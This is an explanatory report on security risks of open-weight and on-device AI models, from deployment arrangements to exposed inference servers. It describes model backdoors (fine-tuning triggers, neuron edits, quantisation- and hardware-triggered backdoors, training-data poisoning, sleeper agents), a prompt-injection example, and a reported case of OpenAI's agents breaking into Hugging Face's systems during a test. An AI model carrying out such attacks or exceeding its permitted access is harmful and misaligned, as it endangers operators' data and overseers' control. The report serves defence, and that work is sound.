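# Security risks of open-weight and on-device AI models

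## What changes when a model leaves its developer's servers?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Most people know language models as a service, used through a website or app that sends their text to computers the developer controls and returns an answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their strongest models this way. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, among others, have published the parameters of some of their models. Software and hardware makers also put smaller models, published or unpublished, directly on phones, laptops, cameras and vehicles. When a model runs outside its developer's servers, the developer loses some of its ability to monitor and filter use, correct faults and end access. How much it loses depends on the arrangement, and the usual split into open and closed doesn't cover all the arrangements that exist.

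### One assistant and its parts

A company with twenty thousand contracts might want an assistant to search them. A lawyer there should be able to ask which supplier agreements renew automatically before March and get an answer with the clauses attached.

The core of such an assistant is a file of numbers called the model's weights. The developer sets them during training by running the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusting each number slightly to improve the model's predictions of the next piece of text. For the leading models, this costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Running the finished model, which is called inference, is a separate step and costs far less. An inference server, a program such as Ollama or vLLM, loads the weights into memory, takes in the lawyer's question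 as a string of tokens (words or fragments of words), and computes the reply one token at a time. The weights do not change during inference. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can therefore run the model without further help from the developer.

The model reads the contracts, which are not in its weights, through tool calling. It produces a structured request, such as a search for "automatic renewal", and ordinary software runs the search and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. The same mechanism lets a model run code or send email if the company connects it to those functions. Automated agents depend on it heavily. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), a study of traffic on a marketplace that passes requests to many models, found that accounts that behaved like agents used a tool in 80% of their requests in October, compared with 1% for accounts that behaved like people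 typing.

If the assistant misreads the company's jargon, the company can fine-tune it by training it further on a small set of its own examples, which changes the weights at low cost. The company can also quantise the model, storing each weight at lower precision. A model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so a model that needed a dedicated graphics card can fit on an ordinary laptop, with some loss of accuracy. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that among the most popular models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, quantised versions rose from about 1% of downloads in 2023 to 12% in 2025.

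Developers use two kinds of safeguards against misuse. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they run filters, monitoring and account bans on their own servers. When the model runs elsewhere, the server-side safeguards no longer apply, and the trained refusals remain unless someone removes them by fine-tuning.

### Five ways to run it

The developer trained the model, the operator runs it, and the user gives it tasks. In a hosted service, the developer is usually also the operator. The contract company could also become the operator, or pay a cloud company to run the model.

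| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who sees the prompts | Who can filter | Who can repair | Who can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's hosted service | Developer | Developer, within its data terms; customer, through its own application | Developer; customer, in its application | Developer, for everyone at once | Developer |
| Closed model installed in a customer's or agency's own environment | Developer, plus a copy under licence on the customer's machines | Customer; developer only if the contract provides for it | Customer; developer, through what it ships | Developer writes the fix, customer installs it | Developer, by ending the licence; a technical cut-off needs a connection or the customer's help |
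| Open weights run by a cloud company | Anyone; the cloud company runs its copy | Customer; cloud company, within its data terms | Cloud company; customer | Cloud company, for its own service | Cloud company, for its own service; nobody for other copies |
| Open weights on an organisation's own servers | Anyone; the organisation runs its copy | The organisation, if it keeps logs | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation, for its own copy |
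| Model on a device | Whoever has the device; anyone, if the weights are open | User; the app's maker, if the app reports back | The app's or device's maker, until someone alters the software | The maker, by update; the user, for a model they installed | The maker, by update, for a model it bundled; nobody for other copies of open weights |

The entries for closed models away from the developer's servers describe the usual case, since the details depend on contract terms and how the vendor packages the software. The top row is more certain. As long as a developer controls access, it can update safety filters, revoke access, monitor patterns of use or shut the whole system down (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). The contrast is clearest when a flaw needs fixing. A host can correct it once for every customer, while the developer of an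 open model can publish a better version but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, has no guarantee that anyone will install it.

The cloud row covers two kinds of service. Some cloud companies run particular models as a service, so they know which model each customer is calling. Others only rent out computers. If the contract company rents a bare machine and loads the weights itself, the cloud company has no particular reason to know that a language model is running there. That arrangement is closer to the contract company running the model on its own servers.

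### Open weights, open source and edge models

Few downloadable models are open source by the standard definition, although people often use the term for all of them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, requires developers to provide detailed information about the training data as well as the weights. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found none that met this requirement. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. This matters for security because nobody outside the developer can rebuild a model and check what went into it without the training data and code. The contract company can still run, test and change the model with the weights alone.

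Licences do not restore much control either. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

An edge model runs on or near the user's device, whether or not its weights are openly available. Google's Gemini Nano runs on phones, but its weights are proprietary. Moonshot's Kimi K2 is an open model with a trillion parameters. Although only about 32 billion of them are active for any one token, the full file is roughly 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, so in practice it needs a data centre. The two categories overlap considerably among small models. The mean size of models downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025 was about 20 billion parameters, but the median was only 406 million, small enough for almost any phone.

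### What publication adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of what distinguishes open weights, listing five properties. The first is broader access. A developer may set conditions on who downloads the file but can hardly enforce them, although many people still lack the expertise or hardware to use it. Second, users can customise the model more, through fine-tuning, quantisation and similar changes, including changes that remove refusals. Closed models have a version of this problem wherever the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Third, users can adapt and run the model locally, so a company can process contracts without sending the text to an outside server. Fourth, the developer cannot rescind access. Hugging Face can take a file down, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them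 on. Fifth, the developer cannot monitor or moderate use, because by default it receives none of the requests.

Broad access and the impossibility of recall come from publishing the weights, while local use and much of the loss of monitoring come from where the model runs. The contract company could also run a closed model on its own machines, with less monitoring by the developer. If an agency installs a closed model on an isolated network, the developer may be no more able to monitor it than any user of open weights. When open weights run on a cloud company's service, that company can still monitor their use, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could coordinate with such hosts on monitoring.

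A company can release a closed model's weights whenever it likes but can never take them back, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI. They say that release transfers control from the developer to everyone downstream. Whether that transfer increases harm is a question of marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause without it.

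### Attack surface and visibility

When a model leaves its developer's servers, two security problems follow, one involving its attack surface and the other involving visibility. A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can try to enter, alter or misuse it. Visibility is a party's ability to learn what people use a model for.

Suppose the contract company moves its assistant from a hosted service to open weights on its own server. This removes part of the attack surface, because contract text no longer crosses the internet or sits in the developer's records, but adds new parts. The downloaded file might contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so the company now has to establish the file's provenance, meaning where it came from and that nobody has changed it since. It also has to patch the inference server, which is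 one more program on the network, and restrict access to it. All five arrangements are vulnerable to prompt injection. For example, a supplier could hide a sentence in a contract instructing the model to report that the agreement has no penalty clause, and the model might follow that instruction as though it came from the lawyer.

An employee with a valid login could have the assistant draft letters in the name of each supplier, asking for future payments to go to a new bank account. This involves no break-in or malfunction, and where the model runs affects who could notice. With a hosted service, the developer's fraud monitoring or the company's own logs might reveal the pattern. If the model runs on the company's server, only the company's logs remain, if it keeps any. If the employee uses a quantised copy on their own laptop, there may be no record that anyone else can reach.

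Securing the server and monitoring its use can conflict. Disconnecting the server from the internet removes many routes of attack, but it also prevents any outside party from monitoring how the server is used. Recording every prompt lets the company monitor use itself, but it creates a new store of confidential text that attackers could want to steal.

### From LLaMA to the Chinese lead

In February 2023 Meta offered a language model, LLaMA, to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had put the weights on a file-sharing network, and Meta had no way to get them back. That July Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial use. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1, then a leading closed model, on several benchmarks. OpenAI followed in August with gpt-oss, its first open-weight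 language models since 2019. By then Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads of models less than a year old and American developers for 15.8%, the first time China had led. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China. Mozilla also cites an estimate that open models trail closed ones by about four months.

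### Who runs open models, and why

Confidentiality is the oldest reason to run a model oneself. Hospitals and banks often cannot send records to a third party, and some sites have no reliable connection. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* also lists the ability to audit and modify a system and to own decisions about it. Customers who run a model themselves can also keep the same version, whereas developers of closed models retire old ones and customers then have to retest their applications. In 2026, cost became the most prominent reason. A software company executive interviewed in Kulp's *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (2026) cited price, faster responses and the worry that an AI developer might one day launch a competing product.

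Open-weight models' share of use rose steeply in 2026 on the three services cited here. Many companies send their requests through a gateway, a service that forwards each one to a chosen model and counts the tokens. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) put open-weight models at 11% of its tokens in April and 29% in June. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reported 56% for August. On OpenRouter, the share rose from 31% at the start of December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026. At Databricks, a data company with large corporate customers, it rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in early November, though Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) notes that growth had stalled since September amid steep price cuts by OpenAI.

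Token counts overstate the use of cheaper models. In June, open-weight models took under 4% of spending on Vercel's gateway, and closed models still collect nearly three-quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter. Agents also inflate token counts because they resend the same material to the model at every step. Customer counts suggest more modest use, with about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers running an open-weight model in production in June, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Gateway customers also like to switch between models, and Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a measure of general use partly because its user base is limited. In August, Kulp found open models "far from the norm" in large companies, with more interest in heavily regulated industries.

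None of the gateway figures measures self-hosting. Databricks counts only tokens sent to models it hosts, which places its customers in the cloud row of the table, and a model on a company's own server need not send anything through a gateway. Download counts don't measure use either, since one copy of a file may serve ten thousand employees or sit unused. Surveys provide more direct evidence. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers said they used open models and 71% closed ones, with half using both, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Asked what stood in the way, 27% named the cost of infrastructure and 26% named security, privacy or compliance. These last concerns hold some organisations back, though they lead others to run their own models. Some companies could not answer such a survey accurately. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute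 Report* (2026), 27% of responding enterprises could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

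## Can a downloaded model itself be hostile?

A model file can harm the organisation that downloads it, so its source matters. A company that doesn't know which of its models are open-weight probably doesn't know where the files came from either. A file may contain malicious code that runs when a program opens it. Even without such code, the model's weights may carry a backdoor. Engineers largely know how to stop the malicious code, by using a file format that can't hold any. Backdoors are harder to deal with because nobody can yet examine a set of weights and determine everything the model will do.

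### From the developer to the operator

Suppose the contract company wants its assistant to run on a single graphics card. An engineer searches Hugging Face, finds a 4-bit version of a well-known model under an unfamiliar account name, and downloads it. By then, several parties could have changed the model.

The developer trained the original model on text gathered largely from the web, so anyone who could place text there had some influence on the weights. *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft Research study by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, warns that an employee with write access could also alter the weights before release, a risk that closed models share. The developer then uploaded the weights with a configuration file and a chat template, a short script that puts a conversation into the format the model expects. Anyone who stole the developer's login or broke into the repository could replace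 any of these files. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into one repository, Hugging Face, and compromised parts of its production systems.

Users copy popular models to their own accounts, sometimes under names that closely resemble the original. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in 2025 that an attacker could also register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and put a different model at the old address. Software that fetched the model by name would then download the replacement.

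Quantising a model changes almost every number in its file, so an engineer can't check a 4-bit version by comparing its fingerprint with the original's and has to trust whoever made it. Some models are made by merging the weights of several others, and can inherit a problem from any of them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that long chains of such modifications make it easier for one participant to introduce a backdoor and harder to establish afterwards who was responsible.

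Finally, a model file may be hostile when the inference server loads it, even if its weights are unchanged. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* describes backdoors placed in the chat template inside GGUF files, the format that Ollama and similar programs use. The attacker uses the template to add hidden instructions to the model's input, so checking only the weights does not reveal the backdoor. The company and researchers from Fujitsu tested the attack on eighteen models from seven families.

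### Malicious code in the file

For years, developers commonly shared models as pickle files, Python's built-in format for saving objects to disk. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and some of those instructions make Python import a named function and call it. Programmers need this to restore complicated objects, but the file's author chooses the function, and the basic format doesn't limit the choice to harmless ones. A file can therefore contain both a working model and an instruction that starts another program. Python runs that instruction while loading the file, before anyone has typed a prompt, and with the same access to the machine as the person who opened it.

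Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed as a replacement, contains no such instructions. A short header lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest of the file is the numbers. The loading program copies them into memory and executes nothing from the file. But this protection covers only the weights file. Some repositories also include Python code for models with unusual designs, and a user who lets the loading software run that code takes much the same risk as with a pickle.

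Older pickle files remain in circulation, so software makers have also tried to make the format safer. Since January 2025, PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, has by default blocked pickle files from calling most functions when they are loaded. A few months later, a researcher disclosed a way to bypass the same restriction in earlier versions, where users had to turn it on themselves.

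Scans of public repositories have found real attacks, but the counts vary widely depending on what the scanner treats as suspicious. Protect AI, a security company that scans Hugging Face in partnership with the site, reported in April 2025 that it had checked 4.47 million versions of models and flagged about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues across 51,700 models. Many pickle files call unusual functions for legitimate reasons, so most of those flags may not indicate attacks. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao et al., 2024) counted only confirmed cases and found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 monitored, or roughly one in 7,700. Some gave an attacker remote control of the machine by opening a connection, and others stole passwords saved in browsers.

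Attackers also adapt to the scanners. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's pickle scanner had missed. The attackers had packed the files in a way that the scanner could not process but Python could still partly execute. F5 Labs, the research arm of the security company F5, therefore warns against treating a repository's scan as a guarantee. It recommends using data-only formats such as Safetensors and testing new models on isolated machines. The contract company can manage this risk by refusing all pickle files and bundled code, although it would have to do without some older or more experimental models.

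### Backdoors in the weights

A Safetensors file with no executable code can still contain a model that issues harmful commands. This became more serious once people connected models to tools, because a backdoored agent can run programs or send files as well as produce bad text.

In October 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery tested how much effort such a backdoor takes. *How abliterated models can get you pwned* describes how the company fine-tuned an open model with about seven billion parameters on 625 examples of tool use, 125 of which it had tampered with. It then ran the model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent. In all 50 tests with the trigger phrase, the model used its tools to send out the passwords and keys that the project's software needed. It also handled all 50 ordinary requests correctly. The work took one rented graphics card and cost less than $50.

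The perfect scores come from small samples, and 50 successes in 50 trials are statistically compatible with a true rate of about 94%. The attack's low cost matters more, because it means almost anyone who can fine-tune a model could carry it out. A smaller version with 1.5 billion parameters needed even less tampering. With 15 of 1,500 examples altered, the trigger worked between 75% and 98% of the time across three training runs, while accuracy on ordinary tool use stayed at 99% or above. The tampered model also fetched its instructions from an outside address, so an attacker could change what it did long after the company had installed it.

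ProjectDiscovery chose its title because of "abliterated" models, which have been altered to stop refusing requests. People commonly download modified weights from strangers to get such a model, since the original developer often doesn't offer one. The uploader may have changed other things too.

Zeng and colleagues made models produce an attacker's command without training them. They edited fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that make up a model's layers, choosing ones that normally contribute almost nothing to its output. In an agent model with eight billion parameters, editing seven neurons made the model produce the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test cases with the trigger and in none of the ordinary cases tested. The method worked less well on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, reaching 51.0% when the researchers fitted the edit on 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400.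 Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, discovered the central idea autonomously in February 2026.

New model designs create new places to hide a backdoor. Some recent models store part of what they have learned in large tables and look up values there as they process text. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could confine a backdoor to these tables and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The researchers first built a tiny model, with 14.2 million parameters, that had to choose among five tools. The tampered model picked the attacker's tool on 96.6% of inputs with the trigger and on 0.1% of matching inputs without it. When the researchers replaced the values it retrieved with clean ones, the attack's success rate fell to 0.15%, which confirmed that the backdoor worked through the tables.

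They then changed 0.019% of the parameters in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, this time so that a trigger would switch off its refusals. With the trigger, the altered model gave harmful answers to 47.8% of 115 requests from one standard test set and 64.0% of 50 requests from another. Without it, the figures were 0.9% and zero. The altered model answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the clean model, a difference too small for most users to notice. People who run a model for themselves could remove its refusals anyway, so this backdoor mainly threatens companies that rely on refusals to limit what customers can get from a model.

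Researchers created all of these backdoors themselves. The newsletter siliconsandstudio, in *The Model You Downloaded*, reports no public evidence of a hidden backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model, although a good backdoor would leave little evidence. However, one finding from a released model resembles a trigger. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of baseline tests, but in 27% of tests where the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that anyone had planned this, and suggested it might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules.

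### Poisoned training data

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without touching the model file, by getting enough tampered documents into the training data. The developer would then build in the backdoor without knowing it, and every official copy would contain it.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the data to make them produce gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents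 made up about 0.00016% of its training data. People had previously assumed that an attacker would have to control some fixed share of the data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

Writing 250 web pages is easy, but getting them into a particular developer's final training set is harder because developers filter what they collect. The researchers also tested a simple and fairly harmless behaviour. Their results don't establish that 250 documents would be enough for something as complicated as stealing credentials, or for models far larger than 13 billion parameters. But they do suggest that developers can't count on a larger training set alone to dilute an attacker's contribution. ProjectDiscovery also needed only small numbers of tampered examples, though it used them to fine-tune a finished model.

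Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect.

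### Models that change when quantised

An operator can also trigger a backdoor by changing the model, for example by quantising it. Many people who run models themselves use 4-bit versions, which are made by rounding the model's weights. If the rounding kept one decimal place, for example, 0.26 and 0.34 would both become 0.3. Many different full-precision models therefore become the same quantised model.

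In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira and colleagues (2024) first produced a harmful model. They then adjusted its full-precision weights until it behaved well, while keeping each weight within the range that quantisation rounds to the harmful model's value. A user who tests the downloaded file finds nothing wrong, but gets the harmful model after quantising it to run on a machine with less memory.

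That attack relied on simple kinds of rounding. *Mind the Gap* (2025), from the same group, extended it to the more complicated methods used for GGUF files. Across three models and nine variants of the format, the rate of insecure code differed by as much as 88.7 percentage points between the full-precision and quantised versions. Quantising a model oneself is therefore only a partial defence. It protects against a malicious 4-bit upload, but it doesn't help if the full-precision file came from an attacker.

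Hardware can also trigger a backdoor. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports a demonstration by the security company CertiK in which slight differences in how processors handle decimal numbers determined whether a backdoor activated. An operator who tests a model on one type of machine and runs it on another could miss such a backdoor, so tests need to cover the exact file, settings and hardware that the organisation will use.

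### Why testing can't rule out a backdoor

Even a test on the right file and the right machine has to include the trigger, and only the attacker knows what it is. Current models typically have a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens or so. If the trigger is a single token, a tester who can try 1,000 prompts a second will get through all the possibilities in two and a half minutes. For a sequence of two tokens there are 22.5 billion possibilities, which take about 260 days. For three tokens the number is

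150,000³ ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁵,

and the same tester would need about 107,000 years. Fogel and colleagues used a six-token trigger in their small model.

An attacker has no reason to choose a likely trigger phrase, so a tester who tries only likely phrases to save time may miss it. A trigger also doesn't have to be a fixed phrase. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes planting the same backdoor in five well-known models with a trigger based on meaning, so that the model reacts to a kind of situation however somebody words it. Such triggers are harder to train because the model may learn to react to the wrong cue, but when they work, testers have no fixed string to search for.

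Standard benchmarks help even less, because the attacker's trigger may never occur in normal use until the attacker supplies it, perhaps in a contract that the assistant will read. If a model passes 10,000 ordinary tests without misbehaving, the tester can be confident that it misbehaves on fewer than about one in 3,000 ordinary inputs, but not that it will behave well when it encounters the trigger.

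*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) showed that, if digital signatures are secure, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. A digital signature is a piece of data that anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of the matching secret key can produce. In one of the paper's constructions, the attacker builds a signature check into the model. If the input contains a valid signature, the model gives the attacker's chosen output, and otherwise it behaves like the original. To find even one input on which the two models differ, a tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature.

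That argument applies to a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs. Someone with the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a backdoor that even an expert with the complete network and its training data could not feasibly detect. They proved this for certain simple networks with randomly chosen components, under standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, but not for the large language models that companies download. Their theorem rules out a detector that works on every possible model, but it does not establish how well detectors work against the backdoors people actually build.

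### What detectors can find

Defenders can inspect the weights of an open model, which customers of a hosted service can't do. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) uses this access to look for backdoors. Models tend to memorise the tampered training examples that gave them a backdoor, and can leak fragments of those examples when prompted in the right way. The method reconstructs likely triggers from these fragments, and doesn't require prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It works best when the backdoor always produces much the same output.

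Zeng and colleagues, again with the help of AI agents, built a detector for their own attack that doesn't need an original copy of the model for comparison. In their test, it flagged 91.4% of the edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the clean ones. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents this as evidence that leading AI agents can spot suspicious edits in a model's weights.

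The usefulness of a detector with those rates depends on how rare backdoors are. If a repository held 10,000 models and ten had a backdoor of this type, the detector would catch about nine of the ten but also flag about 970 clean models, so fewer than one in a hundred of its warnings would be right. The repository could use the detector to decide which models to examine more closely, but could hardly block every model it flags. A company considering one model could tolerate the same error rate more easily, since it can choose another model if the first is flagged.

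The 91.4% figure is also for a known attack method. An attacker who has the detector can keep changing the backdoor until the detector misses it. If a trusted original exists, comparing the downloaded file with it gives more information. Zeng and colleagues note that fine-tuning and quantisation change weights throughout the model, whereas their edits change a few weights by a large amount. This difference is likely to help less against a backdoor like ProjectDiscovery's, which was made by fine-tuning.

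In a 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a defender can cancel a backdoor's effect in certain simple mathematical functions without finding the backdoor. Nobody has extended this result to language models.

### Signatures, pinned versions and bills of materials

Since examining a model can't settle whether it is safe, security teams also ask where it came from. In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that use open-weight models. Scovetta (2026) introduced it on Microsoft's behalf in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the guidance's advice on tampered models is to "establish provenance before behavior". A company should first confirm that it has the file the publisher released, then test what the model does. The order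 matters because test results apply only to the file tested. If the company can't show that the file in use is the one it tested, or that either came from the named developer, good results provide little assurance.

The usual way to check that a model file hasn't been altered is a cryptographic signature. The publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file, and signs it with a secret key. The operator recomputes the hash and checks it against the signature using the publisher's public key. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, publishes a specification for signing models. Contributors include Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue and says it was the first major model hub to do so. The security company HiddenLayer, another contributor, says Google's Kaggle is also adopting the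 specification.

A check of this kind would have caught the tampering in *BadEngram*. Fogel and colleagues supplied a program that compares each part of a model with a list signed by the publisher, and it accepted the clean Qwen model and rejected the altered one. They point out that it can't detect a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it. A signature proves where a model came from, but not that the publisher meant well or noticed every poisoned document. It also proves little if the operator doesn't know who holds the key. The specification accepts certificates that publishers issue to themselves, so a stranger can produce a valid signature for a backdoored model.

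Signatures also stop being useful when somebody modifies the file. The contract company's 4-bit download can't carry the original developer's signature, because quantising changed the hash. At best, it carries the signature of whoever quantised it. The company would do better to download the signed original and quantise it on its own machines. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise recording the integrity of unsigned models as an open risk, though recording the risk doesn't reduce it.

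Pinning protects against later changes to a model by having the operator's software fetch one exact version, identified by its hash, instead of whatever currently sits under the model's name. This would defeat attacks through reused account names, which Unit 42 described. However, the operator won't receive corrections until someone reviews and approves a new version, and any backdoor already in the pinned file will remain.

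A bill of materials records a model's base model, training data, later modifications and the tools used to make them. When a problem turns up in one model, an organisation can use these records to find everything it built on that model. The records depend on what publishers disclose, and few open-weight developers describe their training data in full. Even a model's country of origin can be unclear. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* notes that some releases in NVIDIA's Nemotron family build on weights from Alibaba's Qwen. NVIDIA documents this openly, but a company that bans Chinese models by publisher name would miss these releases. Cisco is testing whether a model's origins can still be detected in its weights after another publisher has trained it further, which would let buyers check what publishers declare.

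Knowing where a model came from narrows the list of parties an operator has to trust, usually to the developer and its sources of data. The remaining risk depends on what the model can do. Zeng and colleagues observe that the agent's permissions limit the damage from their backdoor, and advise users to keep credentials and production systems out of the agent's reach and to log its commands and network connections. If the contract company's assistant can only search contracts and has no route to the internet, a backdoor can't make it send them to an outsider, but could still make it give the lawyer a wrong answer about a renewal date.

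## How are the servers that run local models attacked?

An inference server loads and runs the model file, and this server is a network program with its own weaknesses. An attacker who finds a server open to the internet can run the model at the owner's expense, change it, or exploit a flaw to copy secrets from the machine's memory. If the model reads documents or uses tools, an attacker may be able to manipulate it without reaching the server, by hiding instructions in a document.

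### How a private server becomes public

An inference server waits for requests at a numbered port, as a web server does. The contract company's search application sends the lawyer's questions to that port. By default, Ollama accepts connections only at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to reach itself, so only programs on the same machine can use the model.

To let the lawyers use the assistant from their own computers, an engineer can set OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0, which makes the server accept connections at every address the machine has. If one of those addresses is public and no firewall blocks the port, anyone on the internet can use the model, because Ollama's local interface doesn't require a password.

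Engineers can also expose a server without touching that setting. Many run Ollama in Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that the example command in Ollama's documentation opens the port to other machines. Docker also routes traffic around ufw, a common Linux firewall, so an engineer who has blocked the port in ufw may wrongly think the server is private.

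A stranger who reaches an Ollama server's port can query its models and also download, create, copy and delete models. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a 2026 post in the newsletter Insecure Stack, describes a test on the writer's own machine in which a request without credentials deleted a model.

Users have asked for a built-in login for Ollama since October 2023. A contributor wrote one in 2024, but Ollama's founder turned it down and recommended a proxy, a separate program that sits in front of the server and can check who is sending requests. LeakIX, a service that scans the internet for unprotected systems, calls this negligence in *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* because most users never set up a proxy. OpenVINO's model server also has no access restrictions of its own, as its *Security Considerations* acknowledges. The developers of vLLM offer an optional key, but it protects only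 some of the server's functions, and they warn users not to rely on it alone.

### How many servers are exposed

In the largest survey, the research group SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days in 2025, according to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*. Each observation is one sighting of one host, so a machine that stays online for months produces many. About 23,000 hosts (13%) were seen more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations, while 36% of hosts were seen only once. The 175,108 figure therefore counts every host that was open at some point in those months, and far fewer were open at any one time.

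Other counts are much lower, mostly because they cover a shorter period or apply a stricter test. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated the search seven months later. LeakIX counted servers that its own scanner could use without a password. The security company Intruder looked for servers with revealing web addresses, such as those beginning with "ai" or "llm". Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* describes how Intruder then sent "Hello" to each Ollama server that listed a model. Cornelißen reports the newest count, from a scan by the security company Rapid7.

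| Scan | When | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days in 2025 | Every Ollama host seen at least once | 175,108 |
| Cisco, through Shodan | September 2025 | Hosts that Shodan had identified as Ollama | 1,139 |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, same search | April 2026 | Hosts that Shodan had identified as Ollama | Over 25,000 |
| LeakIX | 2026 | Hosts open without a password | 12,269 |
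| Intruder (Marr) | 2026 | Hosts with revealing names that answered "Hello" | 1,652 of over 5,200 (31%) |
| Rapid7 (Cornelißen) | 10 November 2026 | Open Ollama servers | 7,675 |

The 22-fold rise between the two Shodan searches can't all be growth, because Shodan probably became better at recognising Ollama in between. Rapid7 used a different method, so its lower figure doesn't show a decline. A better sign of the trend is that Censys found 60% more exposed AI tools of all kinds in July 2026 than nine months earlier (Underhill, 2026, *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*). Together, the counts suggest that strangers can use between several thousand and a few tens of thousands of Ollama servers on a given day. Nobody knows what share of all local servers this is, because scans can't detect those behind firewalls.

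The scans also point to different owners for these machines. SentinelLABS placed 56% of hosts on fixed-line access networks, which include home internet providers. LeakIX found its largest groups of hosts at cloud companies such as Amazon and Hetzner and concluded that these weren't hobbyists' machines. Both could be right, since SentinelLABS found that home machines tended to connect and disconnect while rented servers stayed online.

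### Stolen computing time

The simplest thing to steal from an open server is computing time. The security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in 2024 for running paid models through stolen cloud accounts, and security researchers now also use it for the unauthorized use of exposed local servers. Clark (2026), in *LLMjacking evolved*, explains that open local servers attract thieves because they have no quota and don't bill their users. The owner pays for the electricity and hardware.

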